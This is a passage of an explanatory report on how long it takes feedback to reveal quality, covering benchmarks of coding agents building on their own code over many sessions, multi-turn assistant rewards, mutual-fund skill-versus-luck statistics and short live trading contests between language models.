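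Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the completion times exclude anyone who failed because the inherited code was too hard to change. Some of those who finished found the task trivial, and one said it needed fewer than ten lines. The original application had only about 2,500 lines, and poor structure probably causes more problems in a program too large for one person to understand in an afternoon.

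The researchers also assigned people at random only in the second phase. In the first, people used AI if they already liked working with it, and the AI group had more Java beginners. Having more beginners should, if anything, have made the AI-assisted code worse, so it does not explain why the researchers found no harm.

The findings of the trial and CodeThread can both be right. In the trial, a person could usually reject or rewrite the assistant's suggestions, whereas CodeThread's agents worked alone. The trial's assistants mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window, and Borg and colleagues say their results predate the spread of autonomous agents.

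### Six months of real changes

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked naturally occurring changes to 508 files that agents had created and 508 that humans had created. Both sets came from the same 100 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from the same period.

In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the humans' files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Changes to the agents' files tended to be smaller. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to the humans' files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively. Humans made 83% of the changes to the agents' files.

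Sawada and colleagues conclude that the agents' code does not impose a significant maintenance burden, but they also offer less flattering explanations for why it is changed infrequently. Developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, or the projects may hardly use them. The researchers matched files by project and date but not by purpose, so the agents may also have been writing files that rarely need changing. Heavily used files attract bug reports and requests, so frequent changes can be a sign of success as well as trouble. Even after six months, it is therefore unclear whether infrequent changes are a good or bad sign.

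Borg and colleagues mention another field study, of 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up, but the code became more complex and automatic checkers gave more warnings. Both may be signs of growing debt, though Patel and colleagues found that measures of this kind did little to predict whether the next change would succeed.

### The decision to merge

Most projects cannot run a trial on every change. Instead, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. Maintainers know the code and often have a good idea of what users will want next. They also have a reason to judge carefully, because they may have to work with the code later. But they must decide before later work shows how hard the code is to change, so they can only predict its maintainability.

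FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is an attempt to reproduce this decision. For the first version, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed their requirements for accepting a change and marked some as blockers. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the points. Besides ordinary tests, the grading includes limits on which files the AI may touch and an AI reviewer for style. It also includes a check that any tests the AI writes fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the fix does not show that the fix worked. The split warning message fails one of the blockers, even though it prints correctly.

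According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the October version has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also tests more for thoroughness, such as whether an agent assigned to fix a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of solutions that clear every blocker may be higher than these scores, since a solution can clear them all and still lose points for style or readability.

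The criteria include things that ordinary tests miss, but maintainers can also overlook faults when they merge code. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Not all of those differences are corrections, but Cognition says its audits frequently found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one case an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and the company reported it to the project. If careful review soon after a merge can find such faults, the decision to merge is fallible evidence even that the code worked at the time.

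Lu and colleagues call FrontierCode the "strongest available signal" of a model's ability to write high-quality, maintainable code. Neither of Cognition's accounts compares the scores with what happened when somebody later changed the code. Researchers could test whether the scores predict this by giving the same agents the same follow-up request on solutions that passed the maintainers' criteria and solutions that failed, then counting how often the agents succeed. Human developers could repeat the test on fewer solutions, though the spread of times in Borg and colleagues' trial suggests that it would require many developers.

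## Projects spread over many sessions

The CodeThread experiments stop after the second change, but many projects run for dozens of sessions, each building on the ones before. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for searching source code. The first request covers only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the next two add more elaborate kinds of search and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the program can satisfy the first request completely, and a reviewer of that session would find little to object to. The second request forces some rewriting, and by the fifth, much of the program may depend on those assumptions.

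### The arithmetic of twenty sessions

Suppose a project takes twenty sessions, and each has a 0.98 probability of being sound, meaning that it adds no fault that would spoil the finished work. If faults are independent and nobody repairs them, the probability that the whole project is sound is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A reviewer who checks sessions at random will approve 98% of them, yet a third of the projects fail.

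Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how long a project can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length at which the whole still succeeds with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success, H is about 34 sessions when p is 0.98 and 69 when p is 0.99. Raising p by one percentage point therefore doubles the length of project that a worker can complete at those odds, though a reviewer of single sessions would hardly notice the improvement.

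The result depends heavily on how likely sessions are to repair faulty work. Suppose a session that starts from faulty work has a fixed chance of fixing everything. If that chance is 50%, the project ends sound 96% of the time. At 10% the figure is 85%, and at 2% it is 72%, only slightly better than with no repair.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes repair easier by saving checkpoints of an agent's memory and working environment, so the agent can go back and try again. This raised success rates on long tasks, but an agent can only go back if something alerts it to the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a much stronger model only 16.7%. The stronger model still ended with far fewer errors, because it was initially wrong 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-3.5.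 Its few remaining errors were probably the hardest to notice.

An error in one session can also cause errors in later ones. This doesn't change the 0.67 chance that a project ends sound, since a single fault already spoils it, but it increases the damage. If sessions after the first fault go wrong 20% of the time instead of 2%, the average spoiled project contains three faulty sessions instead of 1.2, and whoever repairs it has more faults to find. More projects end sound when faults cluster in certain projects. If one project in ten has a 20% fault rate per session and the others have none, the average session is still sound 98% of the time, but 90% of projects end sound.

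Sinha and colleagues found that models' errors led to more errors in a very simple task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best one in this test was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. They then rewrote the conversation history to include more or fewer past mistakes. The more mistakes a model saw in its own earlier answers, the worse it did on turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected. Starting each session with a blank conversation removes earlier mistakes from the model's view, but it doesn't fix faults already in the work itself.

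### Agents that inherit their own code

In *SWE-Milestone* (first released as *EvoClaw*), Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development. An agent works through a project's milestones in dependency order, building on its own code from earlier milestones. The researchers also ran each milestone separately, starting from the original developers' code at that point.

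Scores were above 80% when milestones were tested separately, but in continuous work the best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of milestones, and the completed ones were mostly early. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

A late failure here is either a new feature that doesn't work or an old test that no longer passes. The score combines the share of new tests that pass (recall) with a measure of how little the agent broke (precision):

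precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 of the old ones, or 1.6%, scores 26%. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean the agent did 38% of the work. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, while the damage to older features built up. One early mistake can cause test failures in dozens of later milestones.

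The milestones are the same in both conditions, so harder later tasks cannot explain the drop. Poor early work explains much of it, though agents in the continuous condition also had to work for hours and repeatedly compress their record of what they had done.

In SlopCodeBench, agents design and write each program from scratch. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints, or successive requests. Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, so the agent's only record of earlier work is its files, and it never sees the tests. GPT-5.5 did best of 15 models, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the current request at 28.1% of checkpoints. The difference comes from earlier features that were broken or had never worked. No model completed a whole problem. On the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, the newer GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher, at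 16.33% and 31.63%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They weighted each function by its number of separate paths times the square root of its length, and defined *erosion* as the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5% of runs. Among 473 human projects, erosion rose in 53%, and its average level was half that of the agents' code. The rates of increase are harder to compare, since a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a human change may be only a few lines.

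It is doubtful that erosion caused the later failures. Instructions to avoid bloated code cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The success rate on the most basic tests also fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem. The researchers did not test the later requests on well-made code, so some of that drop could be because those requests were harder.

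Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, tested 20 models on 100 tasks, each covering an average of 233 days and 71 successive changes in a real project's history. The aim is to turn the older version of the program into the newer one in at most 20 rounds. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. The score is a weighted average of progress after each round:

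score = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed by round i. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Raising γ moved models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen up the rankings and models from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek down, so early progress imperfectly predicted later progress.

Chen and colleagues count a regression whenever a change breaks a test that used to pass. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The agent changing the code was not allowed to run tests, which must have made regressions harder to avoid. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to an even split. The researchers suggest that agents meet the easy requirements first and then use trial and error on the hard ones. SWE-CI has no comparison that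 could separate this explanation from the effects of poor early work.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how coding agents build on developers' code and on their own. The researchers built 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once from each starting point. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

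Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The drop was 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. The drop was larger when success also required every earlier test to pass, as in the table.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
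| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Nearly all the harm occurred where the agent's earlier work already failed its tests. In one project, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly, then reused the same faulty logic in the next task and failed that too. It succeeded at the second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

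The 1.9% is close to the lowest repair rate in the arithmetic above, but it does not show that agents cannot make repairs. The tests were hidden, and nobody told the agents that anything was broken or asked them to fix it. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the previous session had produced no valid change. Much of this delay is avoidable, because a team that ran its old tests after every session would catch many of these failures immediately.

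Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is as good a foundation as the developers' once it passes the earlier tests. That fits poorly with the controlled comparison by Patel and colleagues, in which agent code that had passed its tests still led to about five fewer successes per hundred attempts, but the two results may be compatible. When the earlier tests passed, the estimated effect on the new task alone was a loss of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1). The developers' changes in these sequences were also small, with a median of 17 lines, and three such changes may be too few for a bad design to matter.

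### Assistants used day after day

People also return to the same AI assistant for advice or for help with a long piece of writing, and the usual feedback is a rating of each reply or session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) examines how such ratings change with use. In the study, 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that had no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a questionnaire.

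In all three groups, people became more willing to take the model's advice and found the model more useful and competent. Usefulness ratings rose by about 0.14 points per session and advice uptake by about 0.08, both modest effects. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change. The model without personal information kept nothing from one day to the next, so it could not have learned about its users. The users may have learned to ask better questions or grown used to the model. A high rating on the fifth day therefore partly reflects the previous four days, and a developer who treats it as a measure of that day's replies will overrate them.

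Both personalised groups were less willing to take advice after the first session. The model that used summaries had no summaries yet, so memory cannot explain this, but its instructions on how to personalise replies may have been enough to put people off. The gap for the questionnaire group had roughly halved by the fifth day, so a trial lasting one session would have exaggerated the disadvantage.

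After the five days, people in the groups without a questionnaire profile also reported feeling less comfortable asking other people for advice. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot establish that the conversations caused this. But a rating of a single reply would never include this sort of result.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Rating a whole project measures how well its parts fit together. An article may be incoherent even if the assistant drafted a good introduction, a good middle and a good conclusion. But a single rating at the end gives little indication of which reply was responsible for the result.

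Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, deal with this by simulating what happens after each reply. A second AI model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average quality of the conversations that result:

reward(reply) = E[quality of whole conversation | conversation so far, reply]

Quality combines success at the task, brevity and an AI judge's rating of how well the assistant engages the user. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies a program that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user asked for. Another asks what the user needs. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, but only the question led to a correct solution. Looking two or three turns ahead reversed the preference.

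Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Task performance improved by a relative 18.5% on average, but from low starting scores. The pass rate for code went from 11% to 13%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%. Interactivity improved by 46.3%, but this is less impressive because an AI judge's rating of it was part of the reward. A comparison on document editing tested the idea better. Rewards for the immediate reply did worse than rewards that took later turns into account, even when both used the same measures of quality.

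In a trial with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with the trained model than with the original. But on a separate set of questions, training reduced how often the model correctly answered clear ones without asking for clarification, from 90% to 72%.

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) describes a system that learns from ratings of single replies and from a simulated user's satisfaction with a five-turn conversation. It achieved the best long-term results for both simulated users, a child and an expert, while each competing approach suited only one. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the simulated user is a trained model. The assistant is rewarded for whole conversations, and the simulated user's thoughts and reactions become coaching notes on individual replies that help identify which replies mattered.

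A simulated user can supply the next few turns in seconds, which makes these methods practical for training. Their rewards still come at the end of a conversation, which lasted 28 minutes on average in Wu and colleagues' trial. It is much less clear whether a simulator could predict the state of a project after twenty sessions, and a wrong prediction would train the assistant towards the wrong result.

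## Financial advice: years of data needed to tell skill from luck

The market gives an investment manager a real result every trading day, so there is almost no arrival delay. But the results are very noisy because prices move for many reasons unrelated to the manager, so nearly all of the feedback latency is accumulation delay. Funds have published their returns for decades, which lets researchers calculate how long it takes to tell skill from luck and estimate how much skill the records show.

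### The length of the record

A rising market makes almost every fund look good, so researchers first subtract what the client could have earned without the manager. The simplest benchmark is an index such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies. More careful benchmarks also account for the returns on well-known investing styles, such as holding shares in small companies or stocks that have recently risen, because a client can get those returns from a cheap fund that follows a fixed rule. Economists call the average remaining return *alpha*.

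Suppose a manager's alpha is 2% a year, and the yearly excess return varies around that average with a standard deviation of 6%. The *information ratio* (IR) is the first figure divided by the second, or one third. Luck alone also produces differences between managers' averages. As the economist John Cochrane explains in notes on fund performance, if yearly returns vary by σ, luck will spread the averages over T years by σ/√T. Dividing a manager's average by that amount gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the record stands out from luck:

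t = 2% / (6% / √T) = IR × √T

T = (t / IR)²

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, which a manager with no skill has roughly a one in forty chance of exceeding. A manager with an information ratio of one third would need 36 years to reach it. Brad Steiman of the fund company Dimensional gives the same figure in an article for Advisor.ca. Dimensional has an interest in this conclusion because it tells investors to buy markets instead of picking managers, but the arithmetic is right.

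After 36 years, the manager still has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because the expected t-statistic is 2 and the actual one is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. An 80% chance of detecting the skill at the usual 5% level requires an expected t-statistic of about 2.8, which takes 71 years.

| Alpha per year | Standard deviation | IR | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
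|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.17 | 144 | 283 |
| 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 36 | 71 |
| 3% | 6% | 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 4% | 6% | 0.67 | 9 | 18 |
| 6% | 6% | 1 | 4 | 8 |

An investor may be willing to act on weaker evidence. Suppose a manager is equally likely to have an alpha of 2% or zero, and the investor picks whichever is more likely given the manager's record. After three years, the investor will be wrong 39% of the time. The error rate falls to 20% after about 25 years and to 5% after 97.

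### Daily data and independent bets

Using daily returns instead of yearly ones doesn't provide the evidence any faster, even though a year contains about 250 trading days. The expected excess return for one day is 1/250 of the yearly figure, but the standard deviation is 1/√250 of the yearly one, so the ratio of return to standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √250. Having 250 times as many observations raises the t-statistic by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. A fund's growth over ten years depends only on its value at the start and at the end, however often the value is checked in between. Daily data do give a better estimate of how much the returns vary.

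Making more bets does shorten the wait, as long as the bets are independent. The investment researcher Richard Grinold expressed this in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management":

IR = IC × √N

Here N is the number of independent bets per year, and IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and what happens. Putting this into the earlier formula gives the total number of bets needed:

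N × T = (t / IC)²

A forecaster who is right 55% of the time on even bets has an information coefficient of 0.1 and needs 400 bets to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. With the same accuracy, an adviser who predicts once a quarter whether the market will rise would need 100 years, while a trader who makes 100 independent bets a year would need four.

Few traders can make that many independent bets. Buying shares in ten computer chip makers is closer to one bet on chips than to ten separate bets, because the same events tend to affect all ten companies.

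### The luckiest of five thousand

The one-in-forty chance applies to a manager chosen in advance. Investors more often search through thousands of records and pick the best. Steiman calculates that among 5,000 managers with no skill, about 125 will have a t-statistic above 2 by luck.

If 100 of the 5,000 managers have a true IR of one third, about 18 of them will pass the test after ten years, along with about 122 of the 4,900 who have no skill. Only about one in eight of the managers who pass is therefore skilled. Steiman proposes requiring a significant result in a second, separate period, which doubles the typical good manager's wait from 36 years to 72.

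### How many fund managers have skill

Judging one manager takes decades, but researchers can learn about managers as a group much sooner by comparing thousands of records with what luck would produce. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues did this in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* (2005) for 1,788 American funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They split each fund's returns into three parts: the part explained by the benchmark, the alpha, and the remaining ups and downs. Then they set every alpha to zero and randomly redrew the ups and downs many times, a technique called the bootstrap, to produce records the funds might have had by luck alone.

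Twenty-nine funds had an alpha above 10% a year after costs, compared with the nine expected by luck alone. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that a sizeable minority of managers can pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs. They estimated that, of the funds with an alpha above 7% a year, about half were skilled and half were lucky.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, came to a much gloomier conclusion from 3,156 American funds between 1984 and 2006. In each of their 10,000 simulations, they drew whole months at random and gave every fund its results from those same months. This preserves the luck that funds share, such as when technology shares have a good month and every fund that holds many of them does well. Redrawing each fund's results separately breaks up this shared luck, so it may underestimate how many funds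 can have spectacular records at once.

The table compares the t-statistics from the simulations, where nobody had any alpha, with those of the real funds.

| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Real funds, after costs | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
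| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, real funds did worse than simulated funds with no skill at almost every percentile, and only matched them at the very top. Near the 90th percentile, the simulated funds had better records than the real ones in about 90% of the simulations. Yet the real funds there had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they had been in the sample, and investors would surely have considered their managers skilled.

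Before fees, the best funds did better than luck alone would explain and the worst did worse, which suggests that managers differ in skill. Fama and French estimated that true alpha before fees has a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year across funds. The typical error in measuring one fund's alpha was 3.4% a year. On those figures, skill accounts for about an eighth of the variance in measured alphas. If a fund's measured alpha is 5%, the best estimate of its true alpha is about 0.6%. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* reports a similar result from Bradford Cornell, who attributed about 92% of the variation between funds to noise.

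In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated the number of skilled managers by subtracting the expected number of lucky winners from the total number of statistically significant winners. For example, suppose 75% of funds have a true alpha of zero. At a 10% significance level, luck should make 5% of those funds look like significant winners, which is 3.75% of all funds. If 5.6% of all funds are significant winners, about two thirds of them were lucky.

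Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006. They classified 75.4% as having zero alpha after costs, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before expenses, 9.6% had positive alpha. The skilled share after costs fell almost continuously from 14.4% in early 1990 to 0.6% by late 2006, while the number of funds grew sharply. Kosowski and colleagues also found less evidence of skill after 1990.

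These studies disagree partly because they use different tests. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) applied both bootstrap methods to the same British funds from 1998 to 2008. The average manager failed to beat the benchmark after fees under either method. Before fees, 95% of managers did no better than luck under Kosowski and colleagues' method, and 100% under Fama and French's.

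Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, checked the methods on simulated funds, where they knew which managers had skill. Kosowski and colleagues' test too often found skill that didn't exist, while Fama and French's often missed real skill. Fama and French's random draws sometimes included only a few of the months in which a young fund had existed, and so few months can easily produce an extreme t-statistic. Their test therefore overestimated how extreme lucky results could be, which made real skill harder to detect. When Harvey and Liu corrected this fault and tested real funds again, the evidence for skill fell between the two earlier results.

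The share of managers counted as skilled also depends on how much alpha qualifies as skill. If true alpha before fees follows the bell curve that Fama and French assumed, half of all managers have some positive alpha, but only a sixth have more than 1.25% a year. A manager with 1.25% has an expected t-statistic of less than 0.4 when the measurement error is 3.4%. A test is very likely to put such a manager in the zero-alpha group, so 9.6% may well understate the share of managers with some small ability before expenses.

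Returns after costs can also hide skill, because successful managers attract money and can raise their fees. *Measuring Managerial Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2012) therefore measures skill by the dollar value a fund adds. A manager who beats the market by 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million a year, while one who beats it by 5% on $20 million adds only $1 million. The first may be more skilled, even if fees take the whole $100 million and clients get nothing extra.

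What matters to a client is the return after costs, and by that measure the evidence supports only a small number of skilled managers. Track records may still help a little in finding them. Barras and colleagues built a portfolio of top funds each year and were more selective when more of the winners seemed to be lucky. The portfolio earned an alpha of 1.45% a year from 1980 to 2006. Fama and French, however, expected low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of past winners.

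### Advice to households

A household's adviser does much besides picking investments, and a competent judge can assess some of that work immediately. The clearest case is fees, which are in the contract on the first day. At 6% a year, $100,000 grows to $574,000 in thirty years. An extra fee of 1% a year reduces that by a quarter, to $432,000. If the adviser instead offers an extra 1% a year from skilled investing, the table above implies that confirming it would take 144 years.

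Poor diversification is also visible at once. An adviser who leaves most of a client's savings in the shares of the client's own employer has given bad advice, even if the shares later triple. An accountant can find a missed tax allowance or a pension payment into the wrong kind of account by reading the paperwork. The client may not notice any of these mistakes, but another adviser could, so they resemble the mechanic's unnecessary repair more than work whose quality can be judged only years later.

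If an adviser tells a client to sell shares because a crash is coming, neither a crash nor a rally that year will establish whether the adviser can predict markets. An adviser who makes one such call a year and is right 55% of the time would need about 400 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 against chance.

Retirement plans take decades to play out, and each client provides only one result. Suppose one planning method leaves 10% of clients without enough money and another leaves 20%. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error would require following about 130 clients to the end of their lives. That assumes the clients' outcomes are independent, but clients who retire in the same year face the same markets, so the real number is higher. Early results can also make worse advice look better. In a long rising market, the clients who took too much risk have the largest balances, and their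 advisers will probably get the best ratings.

Another planner can still check whether a plan allows for inflation, assumes realistic returns and includes the client's debts. Those checks will catch a careless plan but won't show which of two careful plans is better.

### Language models as traders

In 2025 and 2026, several groups gave language models real or simulated money and let them trade in live markets. Live testing helps because the outcomes cannot be in a model's training data. Most of these tests were very short.

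Alpha Arena, the best-known trading contest between AI models, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. DeepSeek was up 120% after nine days, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*, but it finished the contest up only 5%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* treats the result as a victory for Chinese models over American ones.

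*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-week contest in American stocks and funds, during which the S&P 500 rose 4.3%. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* covers six weeks of live trading. The longest of the four was Rallies Arena, a six-month simulated contest during which the S&P 500 gained about 13% (吳, 2026, *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數*).

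| Test | Length | Qwen | DeepSeek | GPT or ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | 17 days | +22% | +5% | −59% | −42% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 7 weeks | no figure | +14% | −1% | +1% |
| HKU Business School | 6 weeks | nearly +10% | −15% | about even | large loss |
| Rallies Arena | 6 months | −28% | +5% | +78% | +25% |

Qwen won two of the contests and lost more than any other named model in a third. DeepSeek came first in one and last in another. The versions and markets differed, so some of these reversals could be real, but luck could easily produce them. Suppose a model has an IR of 0.5, which would be a good record for a human manager. After three months, its expected t is

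0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25

The skilled model has about a 4% chance of a t-statistic above 2, compared with 2.5% for a model with no skill. If their returns were equally variable, the skilled model would beat the unskilled one only 57% of the time.

ChatGPT beat the index by about 65 percentage points in Rallies Arena, which is much harder to dismiss as luck. Even so, its t-statistic would exceed 2 only if its excess return had a standard deviation below about 46% a year, and a portfolio of a few volatile stocks can exceed that. ChatGPT was also the best of several contestants, so an ordinary t-test would overstate the evidence of skill.

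Jiang and colleagues drew much stronger conclusions from their seven weeks of results. They attributed the weak performance of GPT-5 and Claude to two faults they call consensus bias and reasoning fragmentation. They also compared the models unfavourably with funds run by two famous investors, which gained 10% and 8%. With an IR of 0.5, the expected t after seven weeks is only 0.18, so the weak performance may have been chance. Jiang and colleagues separately scored the models' reasoning against that of real investors, which doesn't depend on seven weeks of prices. But those investors were mostly popular commentators, and resembling them is a sign of quality only if they are skilled.

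*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), a larger test with similar results, had 21 models trade for 50 days in American stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. GPT-4.1 did best in stocks, gaining 6.25%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all the models, success in one market had almost no correlation with success in the other. GPT-4.1's stock record has a t-statistic of about 1.2, even when compared only with holding cash.

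Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing at random, because delaying each decision by a few days made the models' results worse. The evidence is weak for stocks, where a two-day delay slightly improved returns.

Live contests can continue for years, but developers replace their models within months. A model with an information ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

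Researchers can test models on past markets to get longer records immediately, as long as the models don't remember what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022 without showing it any data. Its guesses correlated with the real ranking at 0.69. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance.

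A test can also use future information by mistake if it matches news to prices only by date. Wang tested a simple rule that bought on good company news and sold on bad. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test treated headlines as available from the start of the day, because many of them came out after the market closed. When the test used exact publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

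Wang's own test hides dates and company names in about half the runs and withholds each headline until its publication time. Six models completed 91 runs in the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. None had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year (95% confidence interval −4.7% to 0.1%). Each run covers about one year, so its alpha has a standard error of 7.2% and would have to reach around 14% to be significant. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. The models were small and medium-sized, and stronger ones may do better.

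To get more evidence from each year, Wang also scored the 9,101 individual purchases and sales, following Grinold's idea of counting bets. Over the five trading days after each decision, they did 0.10% worse than the index on average, with a confidence interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. They were about as good as picking a random stock from the same industry. The interval is still fairly wide, since 0.2% a week adds up to about 10% a year. Many of the decisions fell on the same days and in the same markets, so they amount to far fewer than 9,101 independent bets.

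Developers can also try many versions of a trading system and report the best. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected for this. In their example, a developer tries four prompts with three memory settings, making 12 versions. If all 12 are worthless and their results are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2. With 100 versions, the chance is 92%. The review also found that, of the ten studies that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

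*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that counts every trading strategy a model tries. Two leading models searched for strategies, with up to 100 candidates in a search. Some of the strategies made money on data the search had not used, but none was distinguishable from luck once the count included every attempt. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the advantages that researchers had reported for language models also largely disappeared in a longer test covering 20 years and more than 100 stocks.

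A client can find out fairly quickly whether a trading agent keeps to a limit on risk, long before anyone could know whether it picks good stocks. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions that called for 30% cash in uncertain or nervous markets. The share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average.

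## Medical and personal advice

A doctor may wait years to see the result of a decision, and each patient provides only one result, whereas a fund manager gets one every trading day. In the meantime, the doctor can ask how the patient feels, ask colleagues what they think of the decision, or take measurements such as a blood test. The answers and measurements can all look good even when the patient is heading for a bad outcome.

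People tend to see a doctor when they feel worst, and many illnesses clear up by themselves, so patients often feel better whatever the doctor did. A colleague who reviews the doctor's decision can compare it only with current medical knowledge, and will approve a mistake if that knowledge is wrong. A laboratory value usually tracks one effect of a treatment, and the treatment may have other effects that nobody is measuring.

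### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

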